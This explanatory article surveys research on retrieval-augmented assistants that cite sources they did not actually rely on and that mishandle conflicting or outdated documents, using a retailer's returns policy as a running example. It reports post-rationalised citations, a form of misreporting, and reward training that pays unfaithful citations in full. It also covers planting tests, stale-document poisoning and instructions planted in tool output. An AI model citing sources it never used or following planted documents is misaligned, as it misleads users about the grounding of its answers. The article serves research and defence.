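Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the assistant retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model instead generates the answer from its training and then searches for a document to match, it is post-rationalising. It might still cite the first document, in which case the citation is correct but unfaithful, or it might cite the irrelevant nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there.

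Whether an assistant relies on the document it cites matters when that document changes. If the retailer cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, an assistant that relies on the policy will switch to 14. One that answers from what it learned in training may keep replying "30 days" and link to a page that now contradicts that answer. Before the change, the two assistants' replies could have been identical.

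A reply alone doesn't show what caused it, so a test has to change the documents and compare the results. Wallat and colleagues derive two requirements from their definition. If someone changes the relevant fact in a cited document, the model should either change its answer or base it on something else. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

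The researchers tested the second requirement on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, usually two to four tokens, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

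The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", which is too broad. The figure is how often the model cited a source for a planted phrase when it repeated one. It doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

### A control for the planting test

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in September 2026 with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and a control that the original lacked. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in its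 prompt.

A model might have cited the altered passage anyway, so the researchers subtract the rate at which it does so without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

The second term is zero for a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model then gives its original answer because it always picked its most likely next token. For a passage swapped in from another question, the researchers had to measure the term, and it was only 0.2%.

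The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, but this doesn't show widespread post-rationalisation, because the researchers had chosen passages with a citation rate of 100% before planting. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%.

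The table gives the researchers' main measure, the attributable rate for retrieved but uncited passages. The first three question sets use Wikipedia, and the fourth uses other web pages. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other teams trained from Qwen2.5 7B.

| Question set | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
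| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's rate of unfaithful citations on Wikipedia-based questions as roughly one in seven. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate is one in eleven on QAMPARI and about one in eight across all three sets. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower, which is a reason not to apply any of these figures to a retailer's documents.

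The researchers also acknowledge that once the words are in the passage, a model told to answer only from the passages might cite it to follow that instruction. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. A citation that moves also does not prove that the answer came from parametric knowledge, because the model could have read Ledger's name in the right article both times and then picked a citation by matching words. Even so, the test shows that a few shared words can determine which source a model cites. The bed linen rule shares "returns" and "30 days" with the invented mattress answer, so it would be an easy match.

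### Why rewarding correct answers does not improve citations

The three search agents were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers matching a reference answer. None of them cited more faithfully than the base model. Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no significant change on any question set. R-Search had higher rates of unfaithful citation on all four sets, although only the three-point rise on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

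Suppose an agent writes two replies that both name Heath Ledger, one citing the article about him and the other citing the television episode. Both match the reference answer, so both receive the full reward, and training does not favor the first. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in the search, but no part of the reward depended on which passage the agent cited. The agents therefore kept the citation habits of the model they started from.

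Khan and Bhuyan suggest changing this by running the planting test during training and penalising the agent whenever its citation follows the planted words, but they have not tried it. Rewarding citation quality, as Zhang and colleagues did, would not be enough, because if the grader only compares the answer with the source, the model could score well by citing a supporting source it never used.

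The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more. On the Wikipedia-based sets, an improvement that large would have cut the base model's rate by at least half, so the study may have missed a smaller one. The test also gave the agents five fixed passages, whereas they had learned to run their own searches. They might cite differently when they choose what to read.

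### Legal research tools

Lawyers need sources that support each claim, and vendors have sold them retrieval as the way to get them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such promises on three commercial products. They took 40 legal questions word for word from existing sets, wrote or adapted another 162, and registered all 202 publicly before testing so that they could not pick questions to suit the results. The set included bar exam questions, questions on which courts disagree, questions with a false premise and simple questions of fact.

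The researchers graded every reply by hand. They called a reply misgrounded if its statements were correct but a cited source did not support them. For example, a reply would be misgrounded if it correctly said that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted a reply as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it declined to answer or gave no sources for its claims.

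| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was fairly low largely because it seldom gave a complete answer; its hallucinated replies were almost as common as its accurate ones. The published rates combine incorrect and misgrounded replies, so they do not show how common misgrounding was.

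In one exchange, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided. The search may have matched the name "Luther". The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that its link led to a real document.

Better search would not have prevented every hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw sometimes based a statement on an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the product added citations after writing the statement and left out cases marked as overruled, which would have left the statements most in need of checking without a source.

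The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2024, and both vendors disputed the findings. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel Legal, released that August. The study's rates therefore don't describe the tools lawyers use now. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes fast.

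In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested both companies' tools on a different task, answering 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, when answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool reported that Alaska could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, citing real provisions on recovering food stamps and on child support, neither of which allows this. Afane and colleagues had to shorten the background to each question to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit, which may have lowered its score, and some of them had helped build a competing tool. Because the tasks differ, the results can't show whether the products have improved since 2024, but they include the same kind of citation failure.

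In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit examined two briefs that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel. The briefs attributed three invented quotations to real authorities and claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a longer sentence of the kind at issue, when it had upheld one. The court removed the lawyer from the case and refused to pay for the work. A single case can't show how often CoCounsel makes such errors, but it shows that they can still happen with a newer product.

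### The page Air Canada's chatbot linked to

A citation to a correct source can also mislead a customer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, gives an example. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip.

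Moffatt bought two flights, which together cost about $1,640, and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the right page. Before the tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site.

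Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments. Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and it had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a retrieval assistant or even a language model. The case also differs from the mattress customer's because Air Canada's documents covered Moffatt's question. But the decision is directly relevant to the retailer's risk, because the tribunal did not excuse the chatbot's wrong statement of the policy even though the chatbot had linked to the correct one.

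### How much checking helps

Air Canada's argument generalizes to the claim that a citation is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because it lets readers catch mistakes. That is true when someone follows the citation. The Sixth Circuit discovered the false quotations by looking up the cited authorities. Checking can also show that an answer was right. Afane and colleagues followed the citations of STARA, the competing tool, in 181 cases where it had apparently found a law that didn't exist. In 135 of them, STARA was right and the government lawyers who compiled the reference answers had missed the law.

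But the lawyer in *Farris* had every reason to check, spent six hours working on the first draft and still missed the errors. There is little direct evidence on how often ordinary readers check. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tracked whether participants inspected a chatbot's citations with their mouse, and found that participants who checked citations trusted the answers less. When they checked citations that had been chosen at random, they trusted the answers (average rating 7.55) no more than answers without citations (7.73). This comparison included only 193 checked answers, and people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

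Checking also takes time. Westlaw's answers in the 2024 study averaged 350 words, and a careful reader would have had to look up every claim. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that AI legal tools give answers that sound reasonable but often cite cases that don't support them. The defender discovered this only by reading the cases. The mattress customer has less to check, since she only needs to read one page and notice that the 30-day rule is for bed linen.

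The retailer could do some of this checking before she sees the answer. Demir paired a language model with a decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The system accepted an answer only when both models chose the same option, which halved the language model's wrong citations. A person reviewed the remaining questions. A similar check could compare the sentence about mattresses with the passage it cites.

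When a cited source supports an answer, neither software nor a reader can tell by comparing the two whether the model used that source. To check, the retailer could change the number of days in a test copy of its policy and ask the same question again. If the answer stayed the same, the assistant would not be getting it from the page it cites.

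## How assistants handle documents that contradict each other

Suppose the retailer adds a 30-day returns rule for mattresses and later shortens the period to 14 days. If the old page stays in the collection, the search will probably return both versions. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from 30 days to 60, the two versions are almost equally similar to the question, so an ordinary search cannot distinguish them.

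The assistant now has two answers instead of none, but the documents still don't settle the question. If it replies "30 days" and links to the old page, the error is harder to catch than the bed linen error because the page does support the answer. As with a single misleading passage, an abstention rule may not prevent this error.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured how readily models choose between conflicting claims when nothing favours either. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, company or other entity. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the models had to choose one of the two values or "Can't be answered". When the tables named no sources, seven models gave "Can't be answered" an average probability below 3%, and only one gave it more than 50%. The models are no longer current and the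 format was multiple choice, so the exact rates may not apply to a shop's assistant.

### Five kinds of conflict

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that the right response depends on why the documents differ. They define five categories, including one for documents that only seem to disagree, and describe how an assistant should respond in each.

| Category | Example question | Wanted behaviour |
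|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the *Titanic* set sail? Sources give "10 April 1912" and "April 1912". | Answer directly, without raising doubts |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? It depends on the city. | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarise the opposing positions neutrally |
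| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Sources give 35, 37 and 38. | Give the most recent answer, and optionally mention older ones |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One source gives the date of the last episode. | Ignore the wrong source |

If the 30-day page is dated March 2023 and the 14-day page May 2026, the 30-day page is outdated. The assistant should answer "14 days", cite the newer page, and perhaps add that an older page gives 30. The new rule might apply only to mattresses bought after it took effect, so a good answer would also mention any start date on the newer page.

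Without dates, the same two pages could belong to three of the categories. One page may be out of date, one may contain a typing error, or both may be right, one for online orders and the other for purchases in the shop. The assistant should pick one figure in the first two cases and give both in the third, but it can't tell which case applies. None of the five wanted behaviours is to abstain, which suits a web search because other results often show which source is right. The retailer has only these two pages, so the assistant should report both figures and refer the customer to staff.

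### Asking the model to identify the conflict

Cattan and colleagues tested whether models behave as wanted on 458 questions from existing datasets. They ran each question through Google Search and kept the most relevant 512 tokens of each page, with about nine results per question on average. Two annotators independently assigned each question a category and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. Of the questions, 161 had no conflict, 115 had complementary information, 115 had conflicting opinions, 62 had outdated information and only 5 had misinformation.

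The researchers compared four prompts. The plain prompt asked for an answer with citations. The second had the model name the type of conflict and answer in the same reply. In the third, the model named the type first, then received its own label in the prompt for the answer. The fourth supplied the annotators' label. A language model judged whether each answer followed the wanted behaviour, and it agreed with human judgements on 89% of a sample of 100.

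The averages in the table are calculated from the published results for five models, one of which was run both with and without thinking. The other columns show results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking.

| Prompt | Average, all questions | Outdated or false information | Conflicting opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.5% | 74.2% | 36.2% |
| Name the type while answering | 71.2% | 78.8% | 69.8% |
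| Name the type first, then answer | 73.5% | 75.8% | 73.3% |
| Correct type supplied | 88.7% | 80.3% | 87.9% |

Reasoning about the conflict helps, but for Gemini nearly all the improvement came on questions of opinion, where the plain prompt often produced a one-sided answer. On outdated or false information, which is closest to the retailer's problem, naming the type of conflict first raised the score by the equivalent of one question. Models also made a different kind of error there, often hedging or listing several figures when they should have given the latest. For example, when asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model presented a count from May 2022 alongside a higher one as if the two sources disagreed.

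In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 406 of the questions in October 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right type of conflict for 61.3% of them, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash for 70.0%. Naming the type helped less than it had in the earlier test. When Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and judged the answers, 87.9% showed the wanted behaviour under the plain prompt, 91.6% when the model had named the type, and 95.3% when it was given the correct type. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, giving the correct type still helped, but the model's own label made no significant difference.

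Publication dates made no measurable difference to how well the models identified the type of conflict. Khatri and colleagues suggest that models recognise outdated pages from their content, such as the words "former" or "as of". A returns page that only says "30 days" has no such wording. A single error is also hard to spot. The researchers took 96 questions whose sources agreed and planted a false answer in one search result for each. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified misinformation in 52% of cases.

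### A debate between copies of the model

One search can return documents that conflict in several ways. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built the RAMDocs dataset to test this. Each of its 500 questions involves a name shared by more than one person or thing, and has one to three correct answers, each supported by one to three documents. For each question, the researchers also included as many as two documents with a planted error and as many as two that were irrelevant or of poor quality.

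If the question is when Michael Jordan was born, the model should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and leave out 1998, which comes from an altered document. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and none of the false answers planted in altered documents.

Their method, MADAM-RAG, keeps the documents apart at first so that an answer found in only one of them does not get lost:

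1. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares these answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent receives the joint answer and either keeps or revises its own.
4. The aggregator and the agents repeat this for up to three rounds, stopping early if no agent changes its answer.

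The table compares this method with putting all the documents into one prompt. FaithEval has conflicting documents, but each question has only one correct answer. AmbigDocs includes shared names but no planted errors.

| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
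| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

The debate helped considerably when the documents had only one kind of conflict, but on RAMDocs it raised scores by at most six points, and the models still failed about two-thirds or more of the questions. With five documents, three rounds of debate also take 18 model calls instead of one.

The method would help little with the retailer's undated pages. Agents can tell from details in the documents that there are two Michael Jordans. But both returns pages describe the same shop's mattresses and neither shows which rule is in force, so more rounds of debate would not settle it.

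### Measuring whether an answer admits the conflict

Most automatic checks would miss the retailer's problem because they accept a claim if any document supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a check that compares each claim with each document separately. A language model splits the answer into small claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. Two measures follow:

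CS-C = (claims that some documents support and others contradict) / (all claims)

CS-R = average over claims of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

Here D⁺ is the number of documents that support a claim and D⁻ is the number that contradict it. Lower scores are better. The reply "You can return a mattress within 30 days" makes one claim, which the old page supports and the new page contradicts, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 1/2. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so the reply "One page gives 30 days and another gives 14" scores 0 on both measures if the software treats it as a single claim.

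With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the labelling correctly identified whether documents conflicted over a claim in 93% of 2,293 test cases. But the measures treat all sources as equally reliable, so if both pages are in the prompt, "14 days" gets the same poor score as "30 days", even when dates show that 14 is right. ConflictScore rewards an answer for acknowledging disagreement, which Cattan and colleagues want only in some cases.

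Liu and colleagues also tested whether asking models to hedge improves their scores. For 100 contested questions with conflicting web pages, they had three models write a three-paragraph report on the subject of each. One prompt didn't mention conflict, another briefly asked the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and the third gave detailed rules for hedging and attributing claims. The table gives the share of claims in conflict.

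| Model | No request | Brief request | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Liu and colleagues' requests changed almost nothing, whereas Cattan and colleagues' prompts roughly doubled Gemini's score on contested questions, some of them from the same dataset. Different scoring methods probably explain part of the gap. Cattan and colleagues judged each answer as a whole, while ConflictScore may split a balanced sentence such as "A reports X, while B reports Y" into two claims and mark both as one-sided. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their result suggestive.

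More specific feedback worked better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers told each model which of its claims the retrieved pages disputed and asked it to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was given a general instruction to weigh the evidence. Three other models gained between 1 and 2.5 points. On questions where the check found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

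### Recognising the better source without following it

A model might resolve a conflict by trusting the more reliable source. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examines whether models do this, using invented facts about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters. In one example, a document in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a piece of fan fiction gives $9.5 billion. Each document came with a matching web address, and the prompt told models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

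All the models could name the better source when asked directly, but they did not always use it. Averaged over 12 pairings of a reliable and an unreliable source, Llama 3.3 70B failed to give the reliable source's figure 32% of the time and GPT-4o 20%. The reasoning models failed less often, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 9%, o3 at 5% and o4-mini at 4%. When the unreliable document was the only relevant one, o3 repeated that document's figure at least 99% of the time.

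While planning a summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that fan fiction was "not a factual source", then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. In another case, it declined to answer because two news articles disagreed, while stating that the one from Reuters was more trustworthy. These failures fit the view that models detect a problem but don't act on it. The scoring view also has some support here, because the test marks a reply wrong if it gives both figures, as an ordinary accuracy test would. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

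Repeating a claim can also outweigh the reliability of its source. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when the researchers included a social media user's table twice, every model favoured it over the government's, although the second copy added no evidence. Telling the models to disregard repetition helped but usually did not restore the original ranking.

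The retailer could create the same problem by accident. Staff may have copied the 30-day rule into several help articles, while the 14-day rule appears on only one page. Overlapping chunks can also put the same sentence into the prompt twice.

### A document against parametric knowledge

A document can also contradict what the model learned in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ConflictRAG* that a 2024 study by Xie and others found that models tend to follow a coherent passage even when it contradicts their own answer. Schuster and colleagues cite the same study as finding that when passages disagree with each other, models prefer the one that matches what they learned in training.

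In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how models respond to real documents that have gone out of date. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end judges' long-standing deference to federal agencies. They took questions that a model answered correctly without documents and added one outdated document. A Llama model switched to a wrong answer on 30% of these questions and a Qwen model on 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

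That instruction resembles the one a retailer would normally give. It could lead to wrong answers where the model's training is more accurate than the documents, for example if an old help page describes a legal right to cancel that has since changed. Weakening the instruction would also be risky, because the model might then answer questions about the shop's own rules from its training.

In another test, Ahmed and colleagues kept 50 outdated documents unchanged and varied only the date on which the model was supposedly answering. A model should follow a document if that date is before the rule changed and reject it if the date is after. Models given only the dates adapted little. When the prompt stated when the old evidence stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47, and in all 50 when the information was in a table. Smaller models improved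 less. On the retailer's old page, "This rule applied until 30 April 2026" should therefore work better than a publication date.

### A document against a rule in the system prompt

The retailer might instead put the 14-day rule in the system prompt and leave the 30-day page in the collection. The assistant should follow the rule, because the retailer wrote it specifically to control what the assistant tells customers. There is little direct evidence on whether models reliably do so.

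OpenAI trains its models to prioritize system instructions, then developers', then users', and to put text from tools last. This order applies to instructions, but a page that gives "30 days" only states a fact. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) also tests conflicting instructions, which it plants in tool output, so a model could ignore every planted instruction and still repeat an outdated fact.

The retailer's system prompt might add to the problem if it contains the 14-day rule but also requires the assistant to answer only from the documents, since a literal reading would exclude the rule. The retailer could remove this ambiguity by adding a sentence that gives the listed rules priority over any document. It could then test the assistant with many differently worded questions about mattresses while the old page is still in the collection.

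### Choosing a source, reporting both or abstaining

When no rule settles the matter, the assistant can pick a source, report both answers or abstain. Wang, Li and colleagues' system, ConflictRAG, picks according to the type of conflict. It follows the newest source when information has changed over time and presents all sides on matters of opinion. For other factual conflicts, a language model scores each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. The system gives most weight to the criteria on which the documents differ most:

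Eⱼ = −(1/ln m) Σ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ

wⱼ = (1 − Eⱼ) / Σ(1 − Eₖ)

Here m is the number of documents, and pᵢⱼ is document i's share of the total score on criterion j. If the retailer's two pages both score 0.8 for authority, each has a share of 0.5, so E is 1 and authority gets no weight. If the pages score 0.9 and 0.3 for recency, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so E is about 0.81 and recency gets some weight.

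In a test on 200 factual conflicts, this ranking chose in 82.7% of cases the source that people had judged correct. A model asked to choose directly did so in 78.3% of cases, and random choice in 53.4%. On a set of questions built around conflicts, the full system answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.2% for ordinary retrieval. The ranking can't help much with the retailer's undated pages, though, because they would probably get equal scores for authority and recency. The choice would then depend on differences such as how specific each page is, which don't show which rule is in force.

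**Choosing the newest source** gives the customer a single usable answer, and a shop's latest policy is usually the current one. But this method depends on accurate dates. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking documents partly by date cut the errors caused by outdated ones by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were right. They also found that wrong dates could move the outdated document up the ranking. A website might, for example, give an old page a new date when someone corrects a spelling mistake.

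**Choosing the most authoritative source** works on undated pages if the retailer has decided which one takes precedence. The retailer could instruct the assistant to follow the returns policy whenever a help article contradicts it. This fails if staff update the help article but forget to update the policy.

**Reporting both** is the most accurate response when nothing shows which page is right, and it may settle the customer's problem. If she bought the mattress ten days ago, she can return it under either rule, and after 40 days she can't under either. She needs staff to decide only if she is between the two limits. But an assistant that always reports both will raise doubts about questions it could have answered, as models in Cattan and colleagues' test often did.

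**Abstaining** avoids stating a policy the retailer may not honour, which makes sense when a mistake would be expensive. But a bare refusal withholds useful information from the customer, including the fact that the retailer's pages contradict each other.

The retailer should therefore have the assistant follow a page only when its wording or an instruction shows it takes precedence, and otherwise report both. The retailer could also catch many contradictions before any customer asks. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to compare each new chunk with similar ones already in the collection and prompts the user to resolve any conflict. Whoever uploads the 14-day policy would then see the 30-day page and could delete it or add the date it stopped applying.
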